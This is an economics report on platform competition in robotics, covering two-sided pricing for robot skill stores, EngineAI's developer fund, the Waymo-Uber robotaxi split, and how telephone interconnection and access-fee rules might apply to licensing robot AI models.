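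| Monthly pay per developer | Developers | Monthly fee per owner | Owners | Store's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $30 | 30 | $900 |
| $10 | 10 | $35 | 35 | $1,125 |
| $20 | 20 | $40 | 40 | $1,200 |
| $30 | 30 | $45 | 45 | $1,125 |
| $40 | 40 | $50 | 50 | $900 |

The store does best if it pays each developer $20 and charges each owner $40. One more developer would let it charge all 40 owners $1 more, for a gain of $40. But to attract a 21st developer it would have to pay $21 to each of them, which would raise its bill from $400 to $441. The gain no longer covers the cost. Armstrong's rule gives the same fees:

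Owners: 0 − 0 × 20 + 40/1 = 40

Developers: 0 − 1 × 40 + 20/1 = −20

The example also passes Rochet and Tirole's test. The two fees add up to $20. If the store charged owners $30 and paid developers $10, the total would be the same and the store would still have 40 owners, but it would have ten developers instead of 20.

### Prices below cost

The store loses $20 a month on every developer, which could look like predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss to drive out a rival and then raises its price. In *Brooke Group* (1993), the US Supreme Court required a plaintiff to show that the price was below cost and that the firm was likely to recover its losses later. The skill store has no rival to drive out. Each month it recovers from owners the $400 it pays developers, and it could do so indefinitely.

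Platforms price this way even when they compete. In standard models of platform competition, each platform gives a group a discount for the other users that group attracts, and *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly* (2025) finds the same when the platforms differ in size and quality. *The Industrial Organization of Markets with Two-Sided Platforms* describes fees below cost for one group as "prevalent, although not universal". A low fee for developers is therefore weak evidence of either market power or predation.

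A court could consider owners and developers together and ask whether the payment makes sense without a rival's exit. If the store paid developers $50, it would make $525, less than the $900 it would make with no developers. It might do that to leave a competing store without software, but it might also be new and expect more owners later. Even an overall loss therefore doesn't prove that the payment makes sense only if a rival exits.

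### When one platform takes the whole market

Belleflamme and Peitz (2016), in *Platforms and network effects*, list the conditions under which a market tips (everyone ends up on one platform). Each group must care a lot about the size of the other, the platforms must be close substitutes, and users must singlehome (use only one platform at a time).

Suppose 100 robot owners and 100 developers each choose between two stores. A developer gains $20 a month from reaching all the owners, and an owner gains $10 from having all the developers. Tastes differ, and the most loyal owners would give up $30 a month rather than use the other store, while the most loyal developers would give up $10. In Belleflamme and Peitz's model, each extra developer at one store then attracts 10/30 of an owner, and each extra owner attracts 20/10, or two, developers. A developer who switches stores therefore attracts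 two-thirds of another developer. Each further round of switching is two-thirds the size of the last, so the switching dies out and both stores survive.

If the stores became more alike, so that the most loyal owners would give up only $15, each extra developer would attract two-thirds of an owner. Each developer who switched stores would then lead one and a third more to follow, and the switching would accelerate until one store was empty.

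The winner may still earn little, because a rival with no users can pay one group enough to join, after which the other group follows. Economists call this strategy "divide and conquer". Belleflamme and Peitz show that if the platforms are identical and can charge for each transaction, this threat pushes the surviving platform's profit to zero. The survivor can profit if users can find each other on the platform and then trade directly, because a rival could no longer count on transaction fees to recover its subsidies. Households might do this with robot cleaners after a first booking.

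### Power over developers who need every owner

Users often multihome, meaning they use several platforms at once. A developer can sell the same skill in two stores, but an owner whose robots run one store's software may be limited to that store. Suppose a store has 500 owners who use no other store, and a developer would earn $2 a month from each. The store can charge the developer up to $1,000 a month, however low its rival's fee is, because the developer can't reach those owners through the rival. If 400 of them also used the rival's store, the developer could reach them there, and would pay the first store at most $200 a month for access to the other 100.

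Armstrong calls these markets competitive bottlenecks. *Two-sided markets, competitive bottlenecks and exclusive contracts* (Armstrong and Wright, 2007) finds that they arise when sellers regard the platforms as alike but buyers don't. Robot platforms could fit this description if developers care only about sales while owners care a great deal about which robot they have.

Power over developers doesn't necessarily make a platform more money. In the example with 100 owners and 100 developers, if everyone has to choose one store, each store charges owners $10 and developers nothing, and makes $500 a month. If developers can instead use both stores, at a cost of up to $10 a month for adapting their software to each, each store attracts 75 developers and raises their fee to $2.50. It also cuts the owners' fee to $5, because each extra owner now lets it collect more from developers. Each store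 then makes $437.50 a month. The stores compete away the money they take from developers, and owners get most of the benefit.

### EngineAI's fund and AgiBot's tools

EngineAI, a humanoid maker in Shenzhen, has made the most direct attempt to pay for a second group. *Chinese humanoid robot maker, funds pledge at least 1b yuan* (Tao, 2026) reports that in November the company and several industry funds promised at least 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) to partners that develop commercial uses for its robots. Partners can also get engineering help, robots, data, computing power and introductions to customers. One partner, Duolun Technology, uses EngineAI's robots to direct traffic and teach road safety. In another project, a humanoid connected to the management system of a Luxshare Precision factory in Suzhou collects and delivers materials.

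The fund resembles the $20 payment in the skill-store example, but it will invest in partners, so it may get some of its money back. It is also modest, at about 3.5 times the average investment in Chinese robot AI in the first half of 2026.

The benefits of EngineAI's fund for partners may not stay with its own robots. Flykor, a developer that adapts robots for particular jobs, works with EngineAI, Unitree and AgiBot, and can use what it learns on EngineAI's machines to serve the other two. EngineAI could keep more of the benefit by requiring exclusivity from the partners it funds, but the fund would then be harder to defend as ordinary platform pricing.

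AgiBot gives away tools to developers. Other firms can build on its operating system, Link OS, and its Genie Studio covers training, simulation and the packaging of skills. It has also published recordings from real robots, including human corrections. AgiBot had built about 15,000 robots by June 2026, according to DoNews, so it can offer developers more machines than most rivals can. It also plans to work with the OpenAtom Foundation, a Chinese open-source organization, on common technical interfaces for humanoids. These would make it easier to move a skill to another maker's robot, so the market would be less likely to tip to AgiBot.

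### Several candidates for "the Android of robots"

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called the company's industrial robot business, Intrinsic, "the Android of robotics". In September 2026 Intrinsic released its software for control, motion planning, simulation and grasping under a free licence. Koetsier (2026) says in *Google Is Giving Away ‘The Android Of Robotics’* that Google plans to earn its money from AI models, cloud services and Flowstate, its programming product.

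That plan could work without a two-sided market. If a factory takes the free software and later pays for the cloud service, one customer is weighing both prices, as a shopper does with a cheap razor and expensive blades. Rochet and Tirole use razors as an example of a market that is not two-sided, because a two-sided market needs a user who ignores how their joining affects someone else. Intrinsic would have a two-sided market if outside developers wrote skills for factories they had never dealt with, and more factories attracted more developers.

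Other firms are trying the same thing. RoboParty, a Chinese start-up, has published the drawings and code for a humanoid that runs at three metres a second, along with development tools called Party OS. OpenLoong, an open-source community, has more than 20,000 developers, and the AI company Hugging Face released its own open humanoid project in May. iNews24's *로봇 한 대 팔려는 게 아니다* (2026) describes how Robotis, a Korean maker of robot joints, has opened the software of its AI Sapiens humanoid so that laboratories will adopt the machine as a standard. According to the article, Robotis will need low prices and reliable supply because cheaper foreign robots are already spreading.

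None of them is close to taking the whole market. Developers can work with several makers, the machines differ a lot, and AgiBot's share of humanoid shipments fell sharply in the third quarter while it was giving its tools away. The Android comparison also depends on an app written once running on many devices, and robot skills don't transfer that easily, as the SkelWAM tests showed.

### Do outside developers matter yet?

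Outside developers already matter as contractors. Firms such as Flykor and Duolun adapt a robot to one customer's job, and makers need them because no maker knows every industry. Outside developers matter much less as independent sellers of skills to thousands of owners, the role a store needs them to fill.

An earlier robot app store failed to attract developers. Berengueres (2018), in *Using smartphones for low-cost robotics*, counted about 1,000 apps for SoftBank's Pepper and Nao humanoids but only about 10,000 potential users, and the store had no way for developers to get paid. By comparison, smartphone apps brought in $88 billion in 2016.

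A store for AgiBot's 15,000 robots would be somewhat better. If a developer sold a $500 skill for 5% of them and the store took 30%, the developer would get about $260,000, enough to pay two or three engineers for a year. But few skills would sell that widely, because the robots do jobs as different as dancing in shopping centres, carrying parts and collecting training data.

Most owners therefore gain little from one more developer. A factory that needs parts delivered has no use for a traffic-directing skill. In the skill-store example, if an extra developer were worth 10 cents a month to each owner instead of $1, the store would pay developers $1.50 and make $902, only $2 more than without them. Robot makers are paying for developers now in the hope that this value will grow.

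### Platforms, resellers and employers

Hagiu and Wright (2015), in *Multi-Sided Platforms*, object that Rochet and Tirole's test counts too many firms as platforms. A supermarket that paid its suppliers more and charged shoppers more would probably sell a different amount, so it would pass, yet few economists regard supermarkets as platforms. Rochet and Tirole partly anticipated this, arguing that competition leaves an ordinary firm little room to change the split between suppliers and customers, since one side or the other would leave. A leasing company with many rivals would therefore fail the test, but the only leasing company in a region might pass it.

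Hagiu and Wright propose two other requirements. The two groups must deal with each other directly, which means they keep control of the main terms, such as price and quality. Each group must also spend money or effort to join the platform. A firm that buys from one group and sells to the other is a reseller, and a firm that hires one group is an employer.

Many robot businesses do not meet these requirements. Tau Robotics sets the price of a cleaning visit and supplies the robot and its operator, so it resembles an employer. Qingtian Zu, the Shanghai rental service, is a reseller if it quotes customers an all-in daily rate, and a platform if its leasing partners set their own rates and deal with customers themselves. Intrinsic is closer to a software supplier as long as the factories' customers do not deal with it.

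The choice between enabling independent workers and employing them depends on who makes the better decisions. In Hagiu and Wright's model, independent professionals work harder because they keep more of what they earn, and they can use their knowledge of their own customers. An employer can coordinate decisions that affect several workers at once. Robots make employment more attractive, because a share of the revenue doesn't make a robot work harder. Independent owners still have an advantage where the work depends on careful maintenance or knowledge of a building.

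Classifying a platform as a two-sided market changes the analysis of what it pays developers. The skill store that pays 20 developers $20 each makes the same profit as a firm that employs 20 programmers at $20, because those developers gain nothing from owners. If each developer also earned 20 cents a month from each owner, the store would pay $18.75 per developer, attract about 28 developers and make $1,406. An employer's wage wouldn't fall in this way as it gained customers.

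Tipping is also less likely when a firm owns its robots. The firm and its rivals can each buy their first robots without persuading anyone else to join, and a larger fleet has only a small cost advantage. The firm can't defend a high price to households by pointing to generous terms for independent robot owners, because it doesn't deal with any. If it charges below cost, a court can apply the ordinary predation test without combining prices and costs across two groups.

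A robot maker can be a platform for some uses and an ordinary seller for others. Hagiu and Wright, in *Marketplace or Reseller*, find that an intermediary with lower selling costs than its suppliers should sell popular products itself and leave rarely bought ones to a marketplace. EngineAI may be moving toward this split. Its *独行快，众行远* (2026) announces two robot models and its own inspection system, launched at the conference where it invited partners to build applications. Many sites need inspection, so outside developers may be left with jobs that few owners want done, and too few sales to cover the cost of the work.

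## What do robotaxis show about cars, driving software and the booking app?

Humanoid makers such as EngineAI are still paying to attract a second group of users, but ride-hailing apps have had both drivers and passengers for years. Uber, Lyft and the Chinese company Didi arranged more than 28 billion rides and deliveries in 2024, according to *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation* (Hall, 2026). Several companies now offer rides in robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, and some find passengers through those apps.

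Robotaxis are the most advanced test of who gains power in robotics because they already carry many paying passengers, and different firms often supply the car, the driving software and the booking app. The car is the robot's body and the driving software is its AI model. In Austin, Jaguar made the cars, Waymo wrote the software and owns the fleet, and Uber takes the bookings and manages cleaning and charging.

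Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave 700,000 rides in 2023 and more than 4 million in 2024. By November 2026 it had roughly 4,000 cars in 14 American cities and was giving more than 500,000 rides a week, according to the Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). That is about 18 rides per car per day and 26 million rides a year, or about one for every thousand trips that the three big apps arranged in 2024. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025.

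### Waymo and Uber

Waymo accused Uber of using stolen trade secrets in a lawsuit that Uber settled for $245 million. After one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, Uber sold its self-driving unit and started looking for partners. Fortune (2025) reports that Uber had 18 robotaxi partnerships by mid-2025 and expected them to provide about 1.5 million driverless rides and deliveries a year. Waymo was then giving rides at a rate of 13 million a year, mostly through its own app.

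Uber's app first offered Waymo cars in Phoenix, under a 2023 agreement that covered rides and food deliveries. Waymo kept its own app running in the city. In 2024 the companies agreed that Uber would be the only way to book a Waymo in Austin and Atlanta, and both services opened in 2025. Uber customers in those two cities may get either a Waymo or a human driver when they request a ride. RTTNews reported when the Atlanta service opened that customers can set a preference for Waymo, which improves their chances of getting one but doesn't guarantee it.

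The Phoenix arrangement ended in May 2026. Riders noticed the cars had disappeared from Uber before either company said anything, according to *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (Popa, 2026). Waymo returned the cars to its own fleet, which also makes deliveries for Uber's rival DoorDash.

In July, Uber confirmed that Waymo had given notice that it will open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, the earliest date the contract allows. Waymo's current cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract expires, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Uber will be free to add other robotaxi suppliers in the two cities once Waymo's app opens. Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on the news.

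Waymo and Uber quarrelled over how to run the service, according to a Financial Times report summarized in IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026). Waymo complained about Uber's routing and the cleanliness of the cars, while Uber complained that it had too little say over where the cars went. People familiar with the matter blamed Uber's routing for an incident in May when a group of Waymo cars got lost in Atlanta, and Uber had written a letter about Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. These accounts come from unnamed people with an interest in the dispute, but they concern the same tasks that the contract divided between the two firms.

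The companies also want different laws. In New Jersey, Uber proposed a three-year pilot in which human drivers would provide at least 85% of the trips on any robotaxi platform. Uber could meet that rule easily, while Waymo, which has no human drivers, would have to work through a company that has them. Waymo supports high permit fees for new operators. A flat $1 million fee would cost an operator with 4,000 cars $250 per car and one with 100 cars $10,000 per car.

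Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, gave a simpler reason for leaving. She told Bloomberg that Waymo used partners early on because it lacked scale, and that booking through one was "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders who wanted a Waymo. She also said that Waymo needs a direct relationship with its riders. It can build one fairly easily, because riders lose little by installing a second app.

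### Uber buys cars

Uber has responded by becoming a large buyer of robotaxis. Smart Cities Dive reports that Uber plans to take up to 20,000 self-driving Lucid cars and to start offering rides in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026. It has also ordered 10,000 robotaxis from Rivian, for use from 2028, with an option on 40,000 more. If each car cost $100,000, the Lucids and the firm Rivian order would come to up to $3 billion, and the option would add $4 billion. Uber can afford this, since its free cash flow in 2024 was $6.9 billion, but buying cars is a change for a company whose drivers have supplied their own for most of its history.

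In the Lucid deal, Nuro, a California company, supplies the driving software, Lucid builds the car, and Uber or its fleet partners will own and run the vehicles. In Abu Dhabi, the Chinese developer WeRide supplies the software, Uber takes bookings, and a local transport company, Tawasul, runs the fleet. Both software firms depend on other companies to reach passengers, and Uber can use the competition between them to bargain for better terms.

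As in the robot-hour example, rival AI models strengthen the fleet owner's bargaining position. But Uber's threat to switch weakens once it has bought the cars, because Nuro's software relies on a particular set of cameras and laser sensors. Moving a Lucid to another supplier's software could mean refitting the car and repeating the safety tests. Uber therefore has the most leverage over Nuro when it orders the next batch of cars.

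Software firms also have a reason to run robotaxi services themselves. Mobileye, which has supplied driver-assistance technology to carmakers for years, plans to open its own robotaxi service in the United States in 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Who's Winning The Robotaxi Race?* (2026).

### Tesla and the cars it sells

Tesla makes the car, writes the software and runs the app. It opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and by mid-2026 it was also offering rides with nobody in either front seat. Tesla doesn't have to agree with a partner on routes or cleaning, but it has to pay for the whole fleet unless someone else does.

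Elon Musk said in July 2025 that Tesla would begin admitting cars it doesn't own to its robotaxi service in 2026. *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Tesla has since begun selling the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi, to selected customers. Buyers would then supply the capital and bear the risk of owning the cars.

The buyers' profit would depend on whether they could use another app. In 2016 Tesla told customers they could earn money from a self-driving Tesla only on Tesla's own network. If the Cybercab contracts keep that rule, buyers will be like the competing fleet owners in the robot-hour example, who just cover their costs.

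### Why cars work better on one app

Whether robotaxis and human drivers share an app affects fares as well as the companies' profits. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing*, model a city where the number of robotaxis is fixed in advance, while human drivers come and go with demand. The key to their results is a density effect. The more idle cars there are in a city, the closer the nearest one is likely to be to the next passenger. With the values that they use for New York, the average pickup takes

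pickup minutes = 52 / s^0.4

where s is the number of idle cars. Doubling the idle cars shortens the pickup by about a quarter.

An app needs enough cars to cover waiting for requests, driving to passengers and carrying them. When few cars are idle, the others waste time on long pickups, so there is a best number to keep idle. The table gives that number for 25-minute rides. The last column gives the fare at which drivers would earn $20 per hour on the road if they kept all of it.

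| Rides an hour | Cars needed | Average pickup | Time spent carrying passengers | Fare for a 25-minute ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 645 | 9.8 minutes | 65% | $12.90 |
| 2,000 | 1,208 | 8.0 minutes | 69% | $12.08 |
| 5,000 | 2,804 | 6.2 minutes | 74% | $11.21 |
| 10,000 | 5,349 | 5.1 minutes | 78% | $10.70 |

Serving ten times as many rides takes only about eight times as many cars. Splitting the rides between two apps loses some of that saving. If one app had 8,000 rides an hour and the other 2,000, together they would need about 200 more cars than a single app serving all 10,000.

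### How cheaper cars can lead to higher fares

Suppose human drivers provide all 10,000 rides an hour at $10.70. A robotaxi firm with its own app then takes 8,000 of the rides. The remaining drivers are spread thinly over the city, so they drive further to each passenger and wait longer between jobs. They need $12.08 a ride to make $20 an hour, and drivers who can't get that much stop working. The robotaxi firm can therefore charge $12.08 too, even if its cars cost less to run than a human driver does.

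If robotaxis and drivers shared an app, they would form one dense network. Drivers would still be called last, and a fare of $10.70 would be enough to bring them out. The robotaxi firm would have to accept that fare.

The result depends on how drivers respond to lower pay. If the 2,000 remaining rides needed only a few drivers, and those few would work for $16 an hour, the fare would fall to $9.66. If driver supply is elastic, meaning that a small change in pay greatly changes how many people drive, the required pay stays close to $20 an hour and the fare stays high. Hall reports that studies have found driver supply to be highly elastic, so the worrying outcome, a high fare, is the realistic one.

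Lian and van Ryzin tested four arrangements using hourly ride requests in New York in June 2019, which ranged from 4,720 to 51,166. The arrangements combined shared or separate apps with one robotaxi supplier or many competing ones. In the "elastic" column, 1,000 more drivers raise the hourly pay that drivers require by 20 cents, and in the "less elastic" column by 80 cents. The percentages, calculated from figures in their *Online appendix*, compare riders' total gain with that in a market of human drivers only. The fares and profits are for the elastic case.

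| Market | Fare per hour of riding | Robotaxi profit per hour | Riders' gain, elastic | Riders' gain, less elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier, shared app | $18.97 | $47,805 | +4.1% | +12.4% |
| One supplier, separate app | $27.76 | $113,804 | −4.4% | +7.1% |
| Competing suppliers, shared app | $11.85 | $0 | +9.7% | +23.7% |
| Competing suppliers, separate apps | $11.91 | $0 | +9.4% | +23.4% |

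Riders lose in only one case, when a single supplier runs its own app and drivers are plentiful. Competition among suppliers helps riders more here than a shared app does. Across the whole model, though, only a shared app guarantees fares below those of a human-only market, whatever the demand and however drivers respond. When competing robotaxi suppliers use separate apps, fares can still rise above that level while some human drivers remain.

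A shared app can even help drivers. The appendix shows that in a small market with 500 requests an hour, human drivers alone could not cover their costs. Adding five or ten robotaxis to the same app made the network dense enough for some drivers to earn a living. With separate apps, adding any number of robotaxis leaves drivers worse off.

The fares in the table are far below real ones, partly because drivers in the model keep the whole fare and the app takes nothing. The same appendix estimates that a New York taxi takes in about $87 for each hour of carrying a passenger. Leaving out the app's commission is a large omission, because someone has to run a shared app, and Uber and Lyft together had 98% of American ride-hailing in 2018. A shared app with market power could keep the savings from density as commission. Some economists Hall cites would therefore cap the commission on each trip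 at a fixed dollar amount, so that an app could raise its profit only by arranging more trips.

### When does leaving the shared app pay?

The density effect also helps to explain why a robotaxi firm might join another company's app while it is small and leave as it grows. The example here is the city with 10,000 rides an hour and drivers who always need $20 an hour. A robotaxi costs $6.85 an hour whether or not it is busy, based on the appendix's figure of $180,000 spread over three years. The table shows what happens to a firm that leaves the shared app for its own, assuming that total rides stay the same and the shared app charged no commission.

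| Firm's rides an hour | Pickup on its own app | Extra cars it needs | New fare | Change in profit per ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15.5 minutes | 49 | $10.71 | −$1.65 |
| 2,000 | 8.0 minutes | 138 | $10.85 | −$0.32 |
| 8,000 | 5.4 minutes | 62 | $12.08 | +$1.33 |

A firm with 200 rides an hour should stay on the shared app unless the commission exceeds $1.65 a ride, but a firm with 8,000 rides an hour would gain by leaving even if the app were free.

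Waymo's 500,000 rides a week average about 210 an hour per city, close to the first row, so higher fares can't explain its decision to leave. Avoiding Uber's commission might, although the terms between the two companies are private. Waymo also loses less by leaving when its service area is small, because the cars are closer together. Its Atlanta area covered 65 square miles at launch, compared with the 300 used in the formula.

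### Who owns the cars, and who keeps them busy

Siddiq and Taylor (2022), in *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, find that when two competing apps both get access to robotaxis, the outcome depends on what the cars cost and on whether the apps or individuals own them.

| Who loses from robotaxis? | Apps own the cars | Individuals own the cars |
|---|---|---|
| The apps | They lose if cars are expensive | They lose if cars are cheap |
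| Riders and drivers together | They lose if cars are expensive | They lose if cars are expensive |
| Society as a whole | It loses if cars are expensive | It never loses |

Competing booking apps can end up worse off with robotaxis even if each of them wanted the technology. Where the apps own the cars, this is probably because each buys a fleet to keep up with the other and neither gains enough passengers to pay for it. Where individuals own the cars, low car prices probably bring so many onto the road that the apps compete fares down. On this theory, Uber's orders from Lucid and Rivian are a bet that robotaxis will become cheap, while an app that sold cars to individuals would risk being worse off if they did. Tesla is partly protected from that risk if its buyers can't use their cars on another app.

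The theory leaves out Waymo, the most important company in the American market. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Siddiq and Taylor wrote that independent fleet owners with market power would need a different model and that none existed yet, but Waymo has since become one.

Freund, Lobel and Zhao include a separate robotaxi supplier in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*. They find that in every arrangement that mixes robotaxis and human drivers, the app holds back some robotaxis that could have done the work more cheaply. It does this because it needs drivers at busy times, and they will stay only if it also gives them enough work at quiet times.

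Suppose an app has 1,000 rides an hour in the afternoon and 2,000 in the evening, and the robotaxis can serve 800 an hour. The app needs human drivers for 1,200 evening rides an hour, and they will turn up only if they also get 500 rides an hour in the afternoon. The robotaxis then get 500 afternoon rides an hour instead of 800. If each robotaxi ride brings in $5 more than it costs to run, their owner makes $1,500 less for each hour of the afternoon.

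A single firm that owned both the app and the cars would accept that loss to cover the evening. A separate supplier bears the loss without the benefit, so it buys fewer cars, and the service gets worse for everyone. Freund, Lobel and Zhao find that an open app, where the robotaxi supplier and the drivers bring their own cars, can do arbitrarily worse than a single integrated firm. The remedy is a usage commitment, in which the app promises the supplier a certain amount of work. With careful commitments, an open app does better than a robotaxi-only app or an app that leases its cars.

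New Jersey's proposed 85% rule would do the reverse by guaranteeing work to human drivers. An app would need 850 human-driven rides to offer 150 robotaxi rides.

### How well the theories fit the Waymo case

The split supports the prediction that a strong supplier will prefer its own app. In the New York simulation, a single robotaxi supplier made more than twice as much profit with a separate app as with a shared one. Waymo had to wait until it was well known and then chose the earliest exit the contract allowed.

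The evidence is weaker for the problem of idle robotaxis. Uber's complaint about deployment shows that the companies disagreed over who should direct the cars, but nothing public shows that Uber held Waymo cars back to keep its drivers busy. Most of the reported quarrels were about quality. In Lian and van Ryzin's model, riders take whichever car is nearest, with or without a driver, but Waymo's riders evidently care which they get. A shared app is efficient because it can send the nearest car, but this creates the uncertainty that Mawakana called a crapshoot. If many riders insist on a Waymo, the app can't always send the nearest car, and sharing it with human drivers saves those riders little time.

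Nobody has yet tested the prediction about higher fares. Hall reports that Waymo's rides cost 31% to 41% more than comparable Uber or Lyft rides in 2025, but the theory predicts that human-driven rides become more expensive as well. With Waymo giving around 200 rides an hour in a city, the calculated increase is one cent, far too small to find in the data. Waymo also has competitors, including Tesla in Austin. If Uber fills its app with cars from several suppliers, the market will move towards a shared app with competing robotaxis, the arrangement with the lowest fares in the table.

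Human drivers could remain useful for a long time in such a market. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Of Shared Roadways, Platforms, and Benefits* (2026) asks whether networks that mix robotaxis and human drivers will be temporary or lasting. Lian and van Ryzin's model suggests that the answer depends on peaks in demand. With their cost figures, an extra robotaxi pays for itself on a shared app only if there is work for it in more than 57% of hours. Human drivers cost nothing when they stay at home, so they can cover the peaks.

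### Robots that stay on one site

Much of this doesn't apply to a robot that works in one warehouse or hospital. The nearest free robot is always in the same building, so a supplier with 10,000 robots elsewhere in the city can't reach the next job any faster. Two fleets in the same building might well work better under one dispatch system, but a single customer pays for both and can insist on a shared system, so no rule is needed to protect other customers.

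Robots that travel between homes are closer to taxis, but travel takes up less of their time. A 5-minute pickup adds 20% to a 25-minute ride, while a 10-minute drive adds 8% to a two-hour cleaning visit. A small cleaning service can therefore run its own app at little disadvantage once customers have heard of it.

Switching is also much harder at a work site than in a ride app. A passenger can compare two apps in a minute, which limits Uber's power over Waymo. A warehouse needs weeks of work and a lot of money to change its robot model.

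That cost protects the model provider more than it protects a middleman. A provider could enter warehouses through a deployment company, as Waymo entered Austin through Uber, and later offer customers the same model directly. The customers would keep their recordings, safety review and trained staff, and would only need someone new to maintain the robots. To prevent this, the deployment company could own the robots or fine-tune a second model for the same site. Uber is trying both approaches with its orders for Lucid and Rivian vehicles.

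## Could rules on access to telephone networks work for robots?

A fleet owner that can't arrange to use a second model might want a law that guarantees it access to the first on fair terms. American telephone companies have worked under such a law since 1996, and regulators and courts had forced some connections before then.

### The telephone problem

A telephone is useful only if it reaches the people its owner wants to call. Suppose a town has 1,000 telephones, 900 on one network and 100 on another. If the networks don't connect, a customer of the small one can call 99 people and a customer of the large one can call 899. If they do connect, everybody can call 999, which is 900 more for each customer of the small network but only 100 more for each customer of the large one. The large network's owner can therefore refuse to connect, or charge a great deal for it, and wait for its rival's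 customers to switch.

A new telephone network needs a wire to every home. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002) that these wires, called the "local loop", were the most expensive part of a telephone network to copy. The company that owned them could also refuse to connect telephones made by other firms, and could charge long-distance companies for reaching its customers.

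Most of the wires belonged to AT&T until it settled a government antitrust suit in 1982 and gave up its local companies. Those companies remained monopolies in their own areas. Congress tried to end the monopolies with the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

Section 251 of the Act, *Interconnection* in the U.S. Code, requires all carriers to connect with one another, directly or indirectly. The heaviest duties fall on the incumbents, the companies that already provided local service when the Act became law. An incumbent must

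- connect rivals at any technically feasible point, with quality at least equal to what it gives itself
- lease them separate parts of its network, such as local loops
- sell them its retail services at wholesale prices
- make room in its buildings for their equipment
- give public notice of changes that affect whether the networks work together

Before the FCC orders a telephone company to lease part of its network to rivals, it has to consider whether they would be impaired without that part and, if the part is proprietary, whether they need it. Rural telephone companies are exempt until a rival makes a genuine request and the state regulator finds that the company can reasonably meet it.

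Under Section 252, *Procedures for negotiation, arbitration, and approval of agreements* (2015), the companies negotiate first. If they fail, either one can ask the state regulator to arbitrate, and the regulator must decide within nine months of the original request to negotiate. Other rivals can then get the same terms. The price must be based on cost and may include a reasonable profit.

### Whose cost?

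The incumbents wanted "cost" to mean what they had spent. The FCC chose the cost of providing the same part of the network today with the most efficient technology. The Supreme Court upheld this method in 2002. It gave the example of a loop, the line to a customer, that would cost $100 to build. Interest at 10% comes to $10 a year, depreciation to $9 and operation to $1, so the rival pays $20 a year, however much the incumbent spent on the original wire. The court noted that rates based on past spending would make rivals pay for the incumbents' mistakes, and that incumbents could overstate their costs because they kept the books.

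The method would make it hard to recover the cost of a robot model, which loses value much faster than a copper wire. Suppose a provider spends $200 million training a model, and customers use it for 100 million hours a year for two years. A fee of $1 an hour would cover the training. After a year, a competitor could train an equally good model for $50 million, so the regulator cuts the fee to 25 cents. The provider ends up $75 million short. A regulator that expected the drop could have allowed $1.75 in the first year, and the FCC's rules let states adjust depreciation in this way. But setting that fee would require a forecast of what next year's models will cost to train.

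### Charges that run in both directions

Networks of similar size can cause the opposite problem by agreeing too easily. Each pays the other a termination charge to complete calls from its own customers. The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont, Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole showed in 1998 that agreeing on a high charge can weaken competition for customers.

Suppose a call costs one cent to start and one cent to complete, and half of each network's calls go to the other network. If each network charges the other one cent to complete a call (the termination charge), an extra call costs a network two cents. If the charge is five cents, an extra call costs it four cents on average. The payments between the networks cancel out, but each has less reason to cut its prices, because its customers would then make more calls and it would owe its rival more. The effect disappears if the networks also compete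 on a monthly fee, since they then give the extra profit back to attract customers.

The Act limits termination charges to a reasonable estimate of the extra cost of completing a call. It also allows "bill and keep", where each network charges its own customers and pays the other nothing.

Robot firms could create the same problem. Two cleaning services, for example, might each pass a job to the other when the other has a robot nearby. If each passes on half its jobs, an hour of robot time costs $10, and the firms agree to pay each other $30 an hour, both will set their prices as if an hour cost $20.

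### A fee for the robot model

The robot-hour example shows what different access rules would do. Customers buy 100 − P hours a day at a price of P dollars an hour. An integrated firm owns the only model and a fleet that costs $10 per robot-hour to run. It sells robot work at $55 an hour, and the law now requires it to license the model to other fleets.

The economists Robert Willig and William Baumol developed one answer, the efficient-component-pricing rule, which sets the fee at the cost of supplying the model plus the profit the firm loses when a rival takes the sale. Supplying another hour of the model costs nothing, and the lost profit is the $55 price minus the firm's $10 robot cost, so the fee is $45. A rival whose robots cost $4 an hour pays $49 in total and can enter, but one whose robots cost $12 would pay $57 and stays out. The integrated firm earns $45 on every hour regardless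 of who sells it, so it has no reason to obstruct rivals.

But if the new fleets also cost $10 an hour, customers still pay $55. The FCC rejected the rule for taking existing monopoly prices as given. Supporters replied that the fee would fall along with retail prices. In the example, if several fleets that cost $4 an hour enter, the price drops to $49. The integrated firm now loses $39 on each lost sale, so the fee becomes $39 and the price $43. The eighth recalculation brings the fee to zero. Applying the rule once would therefore preserve the monopoly price, but repeatedly recalculating the fee would leave nothing to pay for training.

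A regulator could instead set the fee at marginal cost, which is zero, or at a level that just pays for training. Suppose training costs $900 a day. If fleets with a $10 cost compete, customers buy 90 − m hours at a fee of m dollars, so the fee has to satisfy

m(90 − m) = 900

The lower solution is about $11.46.

| How the regulator sets the fee | Fee | Price of an hour | Hours sold | Provider's profit after training | Customers' gain |
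|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient-component-pricing rule, applied once | $45 | $55 | 45 | $1,125 | $1,012.50 |
| Just enough to pay for training | $11.46 | $21.46 | 78.5 | $0 | $3,084 |
| Marginal cost | $0 | $10 | 90 | −$900 | $4,050 |

The fee in the middle row looks best, but to find it the regulator has to know both the training cost and the demand. Setting the fee too high is safer than setting it too low. At $9, the provider loses $171 a day. It will keep licensing the model it has, since that costs nothing, but it won't train another. At $14, customers lose about $196 a day compared with the ideal fee, and the provider gets most of that.

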